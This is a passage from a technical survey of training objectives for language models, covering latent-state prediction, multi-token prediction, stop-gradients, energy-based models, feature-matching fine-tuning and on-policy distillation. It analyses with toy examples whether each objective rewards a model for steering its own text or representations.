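In the two-token language, let the context be the first token and the target the second. Suppose the target encoder gives w, x, y and z the one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). After A the target is always x, so the predictor can be exactly right. After B all four tokens are equally likely, and the best single prediction is the average of their vectors, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This leaves a squared error of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, the lowest any predictor can achieve with these vectors. If the target encoder instead gives all four tokens the same vector, the error can fall to zero, but the vector no longer identifies which token came.

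Researchers call this collapse. Dinh and Vo split the loss into the predictor's distance from the average target and the variance of the targets around that average. A better predictor lowers only the first term, but the encoder can lower the second by making the possible targets more alike. Doing so reduces the loss more when a text can continue in more ways.

A stop-gradient on the target prevents the error from adjusting the target directly. Many methods also compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the context encoder. In Dinh and Vo's experiments, each update moved the copy 0.4 percent of the way towards the current encoder. Other methods add a variance term, which penalises the network if its vectors differ too little.

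### Latent prediction on text alone

Dinh and Vo trained an image model and a text model with the same recipe, which included a stop-gradient and a slowly updated copy. The text model, a 24-layer network trained on 100,000 sentences with short spans hidden, still collapsed. The effective rank of its vectors on held-out text, which measures how many independent directions they use, fell from about 4.7 to 1.6, while the image model's stayed near 4.7. The same pattern appeared in five runs with different random seeds, each on its own sample of 100,000 sentences.

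They also trained several text encoders on 3 million sentences and tested their vectors on other tasks. The latent model did no better than guessing, scoring 50 percent on a two-way sentiment test and 33 percent on a three-way test of logical inference. BERT, which learns to predict the masked words themselves, scored 82 and 60 percent. Two methods that explicitly keep vectors varied or non-redundant scored 63 and 64 percent on the sentiment test, so preventing collapse helped but still left them well below BERT.

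Dinh and Vo attribute the collapse to the many valid ways to fill a gap in a sentence. The timing fits this explanation, because the text model's vectors had become hard to predict from context well before they collapsed. However, the researchers chose a training schedule to make the collapse slow enough to observe rather than to give the text model its best chance, so the experiment shows only that the usual protections can fail on text.

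### LLM-JEPA and its successors

Methods for language models therefore usually keep a loss on words and add latent prediction. LLM-JEPA (2025) is an early example. According to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), it treats a description and the matching code as two views of the same content and trains the model to predict the vector of one from the vector of the other. It outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, in tests that included school mathematics and writing database queries. Its main limitation is that it needs paired data.

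Several successors appeared in 2026. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) stores earlier training pairs so that the model can train on them again, and it outperformed LLM-JEPA on four datasets. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) extends the approach to masked diffusion models. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) removes the need for pairs, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026). *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) combined latent prediction with masked-word prediction in a text encoder. The encoder's vectors were arranged differently from those of an encoder trained on masked words alone, but were about equally useful for other tasks.

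LLM-JEPA's gains provide little evidence about myopia. A description and its code are two versions of the same thing rather than earlier and later parts of a text, so a model can match them without looking ahead. The next methods predict states later in the same text.

### LightMTP

*LightMTP* adds a small head that takes the model's last-layer hidden state at one position and predicts a hidden state that the same model will compute k positions later. In the main experiments, k is 4 and the target comes from layer 16 of 24. One version predicts only the state four positions ahead, and another predicts the states at each of the next four positions. The head doesn't receive the tokens in between, so predicting the later state requires anticipating them. A stop-gradient keeps the loss from updating the model through the target, and the head is used only during training.

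The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual vectors, so only their directions matter. In the two-token example, the best prediction after B points towards (½, ½, ½, ½), which has a cosine of ½ with each one-hot vector, so the loss is ½. It would again fall to zero if the network merged the four targets.

The researchers trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on roughly 9 billion tokens of educational web text and compared LightMTP with token-level MTP. They also trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested them on target numbers not seen in training. LAMBADA, in the table below, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. All the multi-token methods look four positions ahead.

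| Training | Extra next-token loss (bits per byte) | LAMBADA (%) | Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| MTP, parallel heads with one layer each | 0.025 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| MTP, parallel linear heads | 0.013 | 42.8 | 55.8 |
| MTP, DeepSeek-style modules | 0.066 | 35.7 | 55.4 |
| LightMTP, one future state | 0.001 | 43.3 | 55.5 |
| LightMTP, four future states | 0.000 | 43.2 | 54.0 |

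LightMTP gained about as much on Countdown as the better token-level methods, with almost no decline in next-token prediction. The token-level models had also trained on 12 to 21 percent more text, so the table may understate how much their objectives harm next-token prediction. The DeepSeek-style result is less informative because it varied widely between runs and used a much heavier weight on the extra loss than DeepSeek did. With a horizon of eight positions, parallel linear heads reached 58.9 percent on Countdown and LightMTP 56.7 percent, so the advantage of latent prediction is that it does less harm to next-token prediction, not that it improves planning more.

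The Countdown models also showed some foresight in their intermediate steps. Each solution consists of three equations, and an early equation can use up numbers needed later. After each equation, the target was still reachable more often with LightMTP than with the next-token model, and the token-level methods had a similar advantage.

Linear probes, trained on the last layer to predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead, measured how much information the hidden states contain about later tokens. LightMTP's states were moderately more informative than the next-token model's. Parallel linear heads did best two to five positions ahead but fell below the next-token model from about twelve positions onward.

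The paper combines the two effects in an "anticipation cost", the increase in next-token loss divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. LightMTP variants had the four lowest values. However, the ratio can be low even when the gain is small, if next-token loss barely changes, so the probe results and the next-token loss are easier to interpret separately.

An optional variance term penalises the model when its target-layer states at different positions point in the same direction. It improved probe accuracy but raised next-token loss by 0.005 to 0.009 bits per byte. LightMTP may therefore have little effect on next-token loss partly because its targets are somewhat alike and so easy to predict. When the targets have to differ more, predicting them uses more of the capacity that the last layer needs to predict the next token.

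### Predicting the next state from the next token

NextLat, the method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, gives the predictor more information. A small network predicts the model's next last-layer state from the present one and the true next token. The target again has a stop-gradient. In the two-token language, the predictor would know whether B was followed by w, x, y or z, so it could predict each of the four resulting states exactly. The error of 0.75 would disappear without any merging. The only remaining uncertainty would be about information that the next state takes from earlier text and that the present state has not recorded.

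The aim is for each hidden state to become a belief state, a summary of the past that is as useful as the whole past for predicting everything that follows. The paper proves that this happens if the next-token and next-state predictions are both perfect. One can then compute the probabilities of the next token from the present state, compute the next state from the present state and each possible next token, and repeat until the end of the text. So the present state must contain everything needed to predict the rest.

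The theorem does not imply that the model looks ahead, so evidence of foresight has to come from experiments. A state that stored the entire text so far would also be a belief state, and on a star graph it could contain the list of connections with none of the path worked out. After training on 200,000 puzzles, NextLat solved close to 100 percent of star graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven (counting the centre as part of each arm). On Countdown, the next-token model scored 33.1 percent. Predicting one extra step raised accuracy to 54.8 percent with NextLat and 39.2 percent with token-level MTP. With eight extra steps, the scores were almost equal, at 58.7 and 57.3 percent.

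The Belief State Transformer is meant to learn the same kind of summary by predicting tokens. One network reads the beginning of a text and another reads the end backwards. Together they predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end, for many pairs of beginnings and endings. In the NextLat experiments, the Belief State Transformer scored 42.3 percent on Countdown and solved the two smaller star graphs but began to fail on the largest. It also took more than three times as long to train as NextLat.

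On children's stories, NextLat's hidden states predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead better than any other method's, with no loss of next-token accuracy. These results did not fully carry over to 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on web text, where predicting one extra step still raised the next-token loss by 0.029 nats with NextLat, compared with 0.035 with MTP.

NextLat also compresses a model's states, which is difficult to distinguish from collapse by rank alone. In models of Manhattan taxi routes, the states had an effective rank of 53 with NextLat and 160 with next-token training. The lower rank seems to be a good sign here, because the NextLat model completed 95 percent of routes when forced to take random detours, while the next-token model completed 85 percent. MTP matched NextLat on detours and had nearly as low a rank, so this benefit did not require predicting states.

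### What a stop-gradient blocks

Suppose the model has to predict its state at position 14 from its state at position 10. Without a stop-gradient, the error would change the weights through both the prediction and the target. The gradient through the prediction would train the state at position 10 to contain more information about position 14. The gradient through the target would train the state at position 14 to be easier to predict, for example by leaving out what the latest token revealed. Attention would carry this second gradient back to all earlier positions, including position 10.

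A stop-gradient blocks all gradients through the target. Gradients still flow through the prediction and, through attention, back to positions 1 to 9. They train the model to prepare information about later text even if no later position uses it, which encourages pre-caching more directly than next-token training does.

The latent loss can still change the state at position 14 in two ways. That state is itself used to predict position 18, so training makes it a better predictor. All positions also share the same weights, so an update that improves the prediction at position 10 also alters the target at position 14. The gradient doesn't include this side effect, so it doesn't push the targets towards being predictable. But nothing in the latent loss keeps the targets distinct, and Dinh and Vo's text model collapsed under these conditions.

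The next-token loss also helps keep the states from all becoming alike, because a network with identical states could not predict text. NextLat makes this point, but still reports better results with a stop-gradient. The loss protects only differences that matter for later tokens. In the two-token language, the text ends after w, x, y or z, so a network could give all four the same final state without increasing its next-token loss. In longer texts, later positions can also read a token's identity from a lower layer, so the target layer has less need to retain it.

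### Future states without a stop-gradient

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, left the target path open. They started from a fault in token-level MTP that they call structural hallucination. Suppose the training routes through a city are station–park–museum and hotel–bridge–museum. The park and the bridge both lead to the museum, so learning to predict the museum two steps ahead makes their representations more alike. A model at the station may then give some probability to the bridge, although no street connects the station to the bridge. In a small linear model of this situation, two-step training did strengthen the false connection.

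The effect was small in transformers that planned routes on graphs. On a random graph, the total probability they assigned to legal next moves fell from 99.5 percent with next-token training to 98.5 percent with four-token prediction. At these rates, the chance that ten sampled moves are all legal would fall from about 95 to 86 percent. In this sense, learning to predict later moves made the four-token model less accurate about the next one.

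As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues trained each multi-step prediction to match the hidden state that the model computes after processing the true intermediate tokens. They also added an anchor, which pulls the prediction towards the fixed embedding of the correct token. Together, these changes raised the probability of legal moves to 99.0 percent, which is still lower than with next-token training.

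Removing the anchor shows what can happen when a model helps set its own target. The table gives the average cosine similarity between states that differ in both position and goal, which have no reason to be alike, and the percentage of new routes the model completed. The multi-token models predict four tokens.

| Training | Similarity, random graph | Similarity, street graph | Routes completed, random graph | Routes completed, street graph |
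|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.02 | 0.05 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| MTP | 0.09 | 0.03 | 87.7 | 95.7 |
| MTP, future states and anchor | 0.12 | 0.10 | 86.6 | 97.3 |
| MTP, future states only | 0.63 | 0.69 | 85.3 | 96.3 |

Without the anchor, unrelated states became far more similar, as expected from the incentive. But the model still completed routes, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues' claim that distinct nodes became indistinguishable. Vectors that share a large component have a high cosine similarity even if they differ in smaller ones, and the next-token loss evidently preserved enough of those differences. The comparison varied the anchor but not the stop-gradient, so it doesn't show how much a stop-gradient alone would have helped.

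### Steering states and steering text

A last-layer state determines the model's next prediction, so an unprotected latent loss could distort predictions as well as representations. In the two-token language, suppose the state after the first token is simply the list of probabilities for w, x, y and z. With correct predictions, it is (0, 1, 0, 0) after A and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) after B. If the model has to predict this state before it sees the first token, the smallest possible squared error is

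0.4 × 0.6 × [ (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² ] = 0.18

The factor in square brackets is the squared distance between the two states. Without a stop-gradient, training can shrink it by making the model's predictions after A and B more alike, for instance by giving x slightly more than its true 25 percent after B. The model would then predict a token less accurately so that its own state is easier to predict. None of the token-level losses on fixed text creates this incentive, and a stop-gradient on the target removes it.

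The factor 0.4 × 0.6 comes from how often A and B open the training texts. The model cannot change those frequencies, so the loss still doesn't reward it for favouring A. If the same loss were applied to text the model wrote, the factor would be q × (1 − q), where q is the model's probability of writing A. The model could then reduce the error to zero by always opening with the same letter. Latent prediction on fixed text can reward a model for steering its own representations, but it leaves consequence-blindness unchanged.

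*Semantic Step Prediction* cites a finding by Herrmann and colleagues that less predictable hidden states tend to accompany correct solutions on difficult problems. This is only a correlation, but if the unpredictable states reflect useful computation, training a model to avoid them could make it worse at hard problems.

### Thinking ahead in hidden states

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's hidden states as inputs but keeps real words as targets. Before the model writes a token, it feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next token's embedding, computes a new state, and repeats this for a set number of steps. It is trained to predict the next true token from the first of these latent positions, the one after from the second, and so on. The latent positions can all attend to one another, so what the model computes for a later token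 can correct its prediction of the first. The model then writes only that first token. Because the targets are real words, the model cannot lower the loss by making the targets alike.

The experiments tested two-layer transformers on puzzles, with one round of latent lookahead right after the question. In ProsQA, the model must identify which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a starting node. The "pause tokens" baseline adds the same number of dummy tokens, which add computation but have no future tokens to predict. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

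| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

Extra computation explains only part of the gain. An ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80.0 percent of the small Sudokus. When the researchers fed hidden states back but scored only the last one, the model did better than with next-token training but worse than with the full method. Ordinary MTP also helped at first but stopped improving as the number of predicted tokens grew, while latent lookahead kept improving. The model did worse when it wrote all the predicted tokens at once than when it wrote one, so the later predictions were more useful for revising the first token than as answers.

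Latent lookahead comes close to the exception in Oesterheld's toy model, where the component that gives the second answer receives the output of the component that gives the first. No stop-gradient separates the latent steps, so the loss on a later token can train an earlier hidden state to be a more useful input. But every target still comes from the correct solution. Changing an early guess does not change which digits the model has to predict later, so the loss does not reward choosing an easier puzzle.

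The benefit has so far appeared mainly in small models trained from scratch on puzzles. When Noci and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and overall about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead this way.

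## Losses on whole sequences: energy-based models and feature matching

Most of the objectives discussed so far train a model on text that it did not write. But when an autoregressive model generates text, it continues from its own tokens, and one bad token can lead it into a context unlike any in its training data. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, cite a measurement of its effects by Braverman and colleagues, who found that models' average uncertainty about the next token grew as they wrote, even in models that predicted real text well. If the models' text were indistinguishable from real text, that uncertainty would have stayed level.

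Some researchers have therefore proposed losses that score whole sequences, often ones the model generated. Such a loss could encourage a model to account for where a sentence is going. Training on generated sequences also removes the protection that fixed text provides, because the model's early tokens can affect its later losses.

### Early attempts to train on a model's own mistakes

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) mixed the two kinds of input. At each position, the model reads either the true previous token or its own prediction, chosen at random, and the share of its own predictions rises during training. On an image-captioning test, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always read its own predictions during training scored only 11.2.

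The problem is that the target stays the same whatever the model's input. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk". *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) proves for texts of two symbols that the true distribution does not minimise this loss, so the loss is not a proper scoring rule.

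The error appears in the two-token language, where x always follows A but is only one of four possibilities after B. Suppose half of the first tokens come from the model, which produces A and B at the right rates. After an A that the model produced, the target is x with probability only 0.55, because the real text may have begun with B. The best probability for x after A is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775, although it should be 1. If every first token comes from the model, the best probability is 0.55 after either letter, so the model learns to predict the second token without using the first.

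Scheduled sampling did not reward steering, at least as Bengio and colleagues used it, because they passed no gradient back through the choice of the sampled token. A later loss therefore could not teach the model to choose a different one. The same is true of a recent related method in *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), which blends each true token's embedding with an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's predictions, and puts a stop-gradient on those predictions. The blend always includes some of the true token's embedding, so the network can in principle still tell A from B. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 44.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4 percent with scheduled sampling and 49.3 percent with the blend.

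Ranzato and colleagues developed MIXER, which trains a model on a score for the finished text. They began with ordinary next-token training, then let the model write the last two or three words of each sentence and rewarded it for the sentence's overlap with a reference. They gradually extended the part that the model wrote until it covered the whole sentence. On German–English translation, MIXER reached a BLEU score of 20.73, compared with 17.74 for next-token training alone and 20.12 for scheduled sampling. When they instead started reinforcement learning from random weights, training never converged.

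MIXER gives every word the model writes the same reward, based on the complete sentence, so training can favour a word because of what it leads to. In the two-token language, suppose the reward is 1 if the model's text exactly matches a randomly chosen training text and 0 otherwise. Writing A x earns 0.4 on average and any text that begins with B earns 0.15, so the best policy is to open every text with A, although B is the more common first token. A model trained this way would not be consequence-blind, but it would no longer reproduce the distribution of real text. MIXER's results also depended heavily on the reward. A summariser trained on ROUGE, another measure of overlap, got a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for an ordinary model.

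### Scoring a complete text

An energy-based model gives each complete text y a single score R(y) and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax over all possible texts:

p(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

The energy is the negative of the score, so texts with low energy are probable. The score applies to the finished text, so it can depend directly on how well the ending fits the beginning. For the same reason, the network that computes it can read in both directions.

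These models are hard to use because the sum in the denominator has a term for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Sampling usually requires a slow procedure that starts from some text and changes it many times. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine this approach with autoregressive models. For instance, *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) describes a method that treats an autoregressive network as an energy-based model during training, and reports less exposure bias on two language tasks and one image task.

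An energy-based model seems to have foresight built in, while a next-token model only looks back. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two are equivalent if nothing limits the functions they can represent. Suppose that the score of a text is a sum of contributions r, one for each token. (If it has no natural division of this kind, the last token can carry the whole score.) For a text so far s and a next token y, the matching next-token logit is

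q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y′. When y ends the text, the V term drops out. Otherwise, V covers every way of continuing after y, because each logit inside the sum includes the V of the position after it. One can therefore compute the logits by starting at the ends of all possible texts and working backwards. Subtracting V from the logits recovers the contributions r, so the map is one-to-one, and both models give every text the same probability.

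This relation is known in reinforcement learning as the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the value of the best future that can follow. The soft version replaces the value of the best future with a logarithmic sum over all possible futures, and it describes the best policy for an agent that also receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. Here the actions are tokens and the situation is the text so far. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability alone.

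### The two-token language as an energy-based model

The true distribution gives A x a probability of 0.4 and each of the four texts that begin with B a probability of 0.15. An energy-based model can represent this distribution exactly by scoring each text with the natural logarithm of its probability, which is −0.92 for A x and −1.90 for each of the others. We assign the whole score to the second token, so r is zero for the first.

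Only one text continues from A, so A's value is ln 0.4. Four continue from B, so B's value is the logarithm of their sum, ln(4 × 0.15) = ln 0.6, or −0.51. The softmax turns these first-token logits into probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the same ones that next-token training would teach. B gets the higher logit, even though the most probable single text begins with A, because its value sums over four continuations. The ideal next-token model therefore already accounts for every possible continuation.

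This kind of foresight is compatible with consequence-blindness. The scores come from the frequencies of real texts, so a first token's value is the logarithm of how often real texts begin with it. The result changes if the score also contains a reward. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. With a penalty weight of 1, the best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each text by exp(reward) and rescales the results. Blondel and colleagues point out that this model is itself energy-based. Suppose that texts ending in x get a reward of ln 3, which triples their weight:

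| First token | Total weight without reward | Probability | Total weight with reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.57 |
| B | 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 | 0.60 | 3 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.9 | 0.43 |

The model now opens with A more often than real texts do, because A always leads to x. It uses the same equation and looks equally far ahead in both cases, but it steers the text toward particular outcomes only when the score includes something other than the text's frequency.

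The maximum-likelihood loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to each training text, not on any such reward. Since energy-based and next-token models can represent the same distributions, the lowest average loss is the same for both. Blondel and colleagues conclude that teacher forcing is optimal if the network can represent any function, and that planning failures come from difficulty in reaching the optimum.

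They present this as a contrast with Bachmann and Nagarajan's work on star graphs, but Bachmann and Nagarajan also blame training rather than limits on what a next-token predictor can represent.

### What a finite network has to compute

The equivalence does not establish whether a real network can compute V. Converting next-token logits into sequence scores takes computation proportional to the length of the text, but converting sequence scores into logits requires a sum over possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Next-token training never computes this sum explicitly, yet the network must learn to output the result from only the beginning of the text. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the logits must therefore both score the present token and estimate the value of everything that could follow it.

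The second job can be hard even when the sum is trivial, as in the star graph. In the three-arm example, the path from 4 to 7 begins with 8. Exactly one correct answer continues from 8 and none continues from 9 or 5, so the values are ln 1 = 0 for node 8 and minus infinity for the other two. To find the node with value 0, a network has to trace an arm through the graph, which networks usually failed to learn from next-token training.

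Blondel and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the logits. If no logit differs from its ideal value by more than ε, the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε, in either direction. For texts of 100 tokens and a maximum error of 0.01, the bound is 2 nats. The bound is very loose when errors are small, because the divergence at each token shrinks with the square of the error. A small ε is also hard to achieve, because the limit applies to every possible context, including ones that almost never occur. A previous theorem shows that some transformer can make ε as small as desired, but its hidden states may have to grow with the vocabulary, and the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights.

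The experiments had to be tiny so that the researchers could sum over every possible text. One set used a vocabulary of 8 tokens and texts of length 4 (4,096 possible texts), and another used a vocabulary of 4 tokens and texts of length 8 (65,536). The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The energy-based model read each text in both directions, and the next-token model read from left to right.

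The two models reached the same loss, as the theorem predicts, and their losses also stayed close throughout training, which it does not predict. In the main experiment, the next-token logits approached those calculated from the energy-based model. When one text had nearly all the probability, the distributions converged but the logits did not, since very different logits can produce almost the same probabilities. None of the data was designed to require planning, so the experiments confirm the equivalence but do not show how well next-token training works when V is hard to compute.

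### Comparing generated and real continuations

Jelassi and colleagues developed a method that trains an existing language model on statistics of its own output. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) takes the beginning of a real text, has the model write several short continuations, and compares them with the real one. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation together with its context. Its hidden states at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth form a long vector φ, the features of the text. The loss is the squared distance between two averages:

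L = average over contexts of ‖ average φ(generated) − average φ(real) ‖²

The data usually contain only one real continuation for each context, but using its features in place of the average adds only a constant to the expected loss. Sampling a token is a discrete choice that blocks an ordinary gradient, so EBFT uses a policy gradient. A generated continuation ŷ receives the reward

reward = 2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the model's other continuations)

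where y is the real continuation and the dot denotes the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The first term rewards similarity to real text. The second is a penalty for resembling what the model already writes, and it keeps the model from producing the same continuation every time.

The name comes from a variant of the loss that adds a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The best model under that loss is an energy-based model, in which the probability of each text is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of a weighted sum of the text's features. The experiments did not include this penalty.

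### Credit for later tokens

The policy gradient multiplies the reward for a whole continuation by the gradient of its log-probability, which is a sum over all its tokens. The update to the first token's probability therefore depends partly on the seven tokens the model generates after it. Next-token training on fixed text never adjusts a token's probability in this way, so it matters whether EBFT would teach a model to favour A in the two-token language.

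Suppose the feature vector has a separate coordinate for each complete text. If p(y) is a text's frequency in the data and q(y) is its frequency in the model's output, its average reward is 2 × [p(y) − q(y)]. If a model opens with A 60 percent of the time and continues correctly, A x has a reward of 2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.4 and each text that begins with B has a reward of 2 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.1, so training makes A less common. Once A falls to 40 percent, every reward is zero. Training takes later tokens into account, but it doesn't reward the model for choosing an opening that is easy to continue.

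This result depends on the second term of the reward, the penalty. Without it, A x would always earn 0.8 and the other texts 0.3, as under the exact-match reward for MIXER, and the model would learn to write only A x. With half the penalty, the model would end up writing A 60 percent of the time. Jelassi and colleagues tried both removing and halving the penalty. When they trained without an additional next-token loss, both changes made the model's next-token accuracy on held-out text worse, while the full penalty improved it.

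The features must also be rich enough that two distributions with the same average features are the same distribution. Jelassi and colleagues show that the loss is then strictly proper, which *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines as being optimised only by the true probabilities. If the features recorded only the second token of each text, a model could open every text with B and still have a loss of zero, as long as its second token was x 55 percent of the time. Jelassi and colleagues only hypothesise that their features come close to being rich enough. Compared with the pretrained copy, a feature network with random weights did only modestly worse, and a larger pretrained network did about as well.

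The guarantee also assumes that the model is able to match the data. Suppose that a small network cannot learn the four continuations of B and always writes w after it. Next-token training would still teach it to give A a probability of 0.4, because the later errors don't depend on that choice. Under feature matching, the loss for a model that gives A a probability of q is

(q − 0.4)² + (1 − q − 0.15)² + a constant

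which is lowest at q = 0.625. The network would open with A more often than real texts do because it handles what follows A better. So although the target is still the distribution of real text, a model that falls short of it can reduce its loss by steering away from its own weaknesses. Jelassi and colleagues did not test whether their models do this.

The training set-up limits how far such an effect could reach. The models wrote eight tokens at a time in the programming experiments and four in the translation experiments, always starting from real text. EBFT therefore exposes a model only to mistakes it made within the last few tokens.

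The experiments also depart from the theory. They rescale the features so that no direction dominates, using a reward that is not the exact gradient of any stated loss. They sample continuations at a temperature of 0.6, while the derivation assumes plain sampling.

### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes a complete program and receives a reward if the program passes all its tests. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for two passes through 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The last two columns combine results on three programming benchmarks.

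| Method | Next-token loss | Feature-matching loss | Solved by greedy decoding (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3 | 72.8 |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5 | 75.2 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8 | 77.1 |

EBFT did slightly better than RLVR on these accuracy measures without running any tests. RLVR did better on another measure when it started from a fine-tuned model, solving 52.9 percent of problems with one random sample, compared with 51.0 percent for EBFT. But RLVR also more than doubled the next-token loss. RLVR sacrifices next-token accuracy for reward, whereas a model without prediction myopia would sacrifice it for better predictions of later tokens in real text.

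More surprisingly, EBFT achieved a lower next-token loss than ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises that loss directly. EBFT can include a small next-token term, but the loss still fell to about 0.25 without it. Jelassi and colleagues' explanation is that their rescaled objective approximates the KL divergence between the data and the model when the two are close. That could explain why EBFT matches ordinary fine-tuning, but not why it does better.

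The methods used different amounts of computation, which may have affected the results. The experiment gave each method the same number of passes through the data, but one pass took half an hour on one GPU with ordinary fine-tuning, about 28 hours on two GPUs with RLVR, and about 36 hours with EBFT, whose code the researchers had not fully optimised.

Training on raw Python code separates the two effects more clearly. Such code has no tests, so RLVR does not apply. EBFT and ordinary fine-tuning had almost equal next-token losses (0.499 and 0.501), but EBFT solved 54.8 percent of problems with greedy decoding, while ordinary fine-tuning solved 50.4 percent. Better average next-token prediction cannot explain this gain. DeepSeek saw a similar pattern with multi-token prediction.

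The differences were smaller on translation, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On COMET, an automated measure of translation quality that runs roughly from 0 to 1, EBFT scored 0.725, ordinary fine-tuning 0.717 and RLVR 0.697. The reward for RLVR was the BLEU score. When EBFT and RLVR both started from a fine-tuned model, RLVR scored higher on BLEU (0.195 against 0.185) and EBFT scored higher on COMET (0.734 against 0.724). As with MIXER, training on a measure helped most on that measure.

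### Eight tokens and beyond

Although EBFT trained on continuations of only eight tokens, its feature-matching loss was the lowest of the three methods at every length tested, and its lead grew with length. This is evidence that the benefit lasts beyond the training horizon. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues prove in their full paper that the measured loss would tend to rise with length even for a perfect model, because longer real continuations vary more. The difference between methods at the same length is therefore more informative than the loss's steady rise after ordinary fine-tuning, which their shorter account, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), describes as a genuine calibration failure.

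A model could produce this result without planning more than eight tokens ahead. If it makes fewer mistakes in each short stretch, it starts the next one from a better context, and the benefit accumulates. Jelassi and colleagues did not examine hidden states or measure a myopia gap, so their experiments don't show whether EBFT models compute more about the future than ordinary ones.

One of the paper's sample programs seems to show foresight. The task was to find the largest prime number in a list and add up its digits. The EBFT model defined a function to test for primes and used it several lines later, while the RLVR model called such a function without defining it. The definition and its use were more than eight tokens apart, so EBFT could not have directly rewarded the model for defining the function in preparation for using it. RLVR could have, because it scored complete programs of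 up to 1,024 tokens.

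## Distillation scored on the model's own outputs

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning compares a model's continuations with real text, while on-policy distillation scores them with a second language model. A student model generates a text, a teacher model computes each token's probability, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher generated, which leads to exposure bias. Developers use on-policy distillation to compress large models and to merge several specialised models into one. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a close variant.

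The teacher scores each of the student's tokens in the context of the student's earlier tokens. The student could therefore lower its loss by steering towards contexts where it already does well. Whether training rewards this steering depends on the use of a stop-gradient.

### One loss with two gradients

Strauss and colleagues compare two versions of the method. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, the sequence-level loss is the reverse KL divergence over complete texts y:

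L_seq = average over y drawn from q of log( q(y) / p(y) )

The token-level loss adds up a separate divergence D at each position, between the two models' next-token distributions after the text so far:

L_tok = average over y drawn from q (held fixed) of Σ D( p(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), q(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

D can be forward KL, reverse KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. "Held fixed" means that a stop-gradient is applied, so the gradient leaves out the student's influence on which text it wrote.

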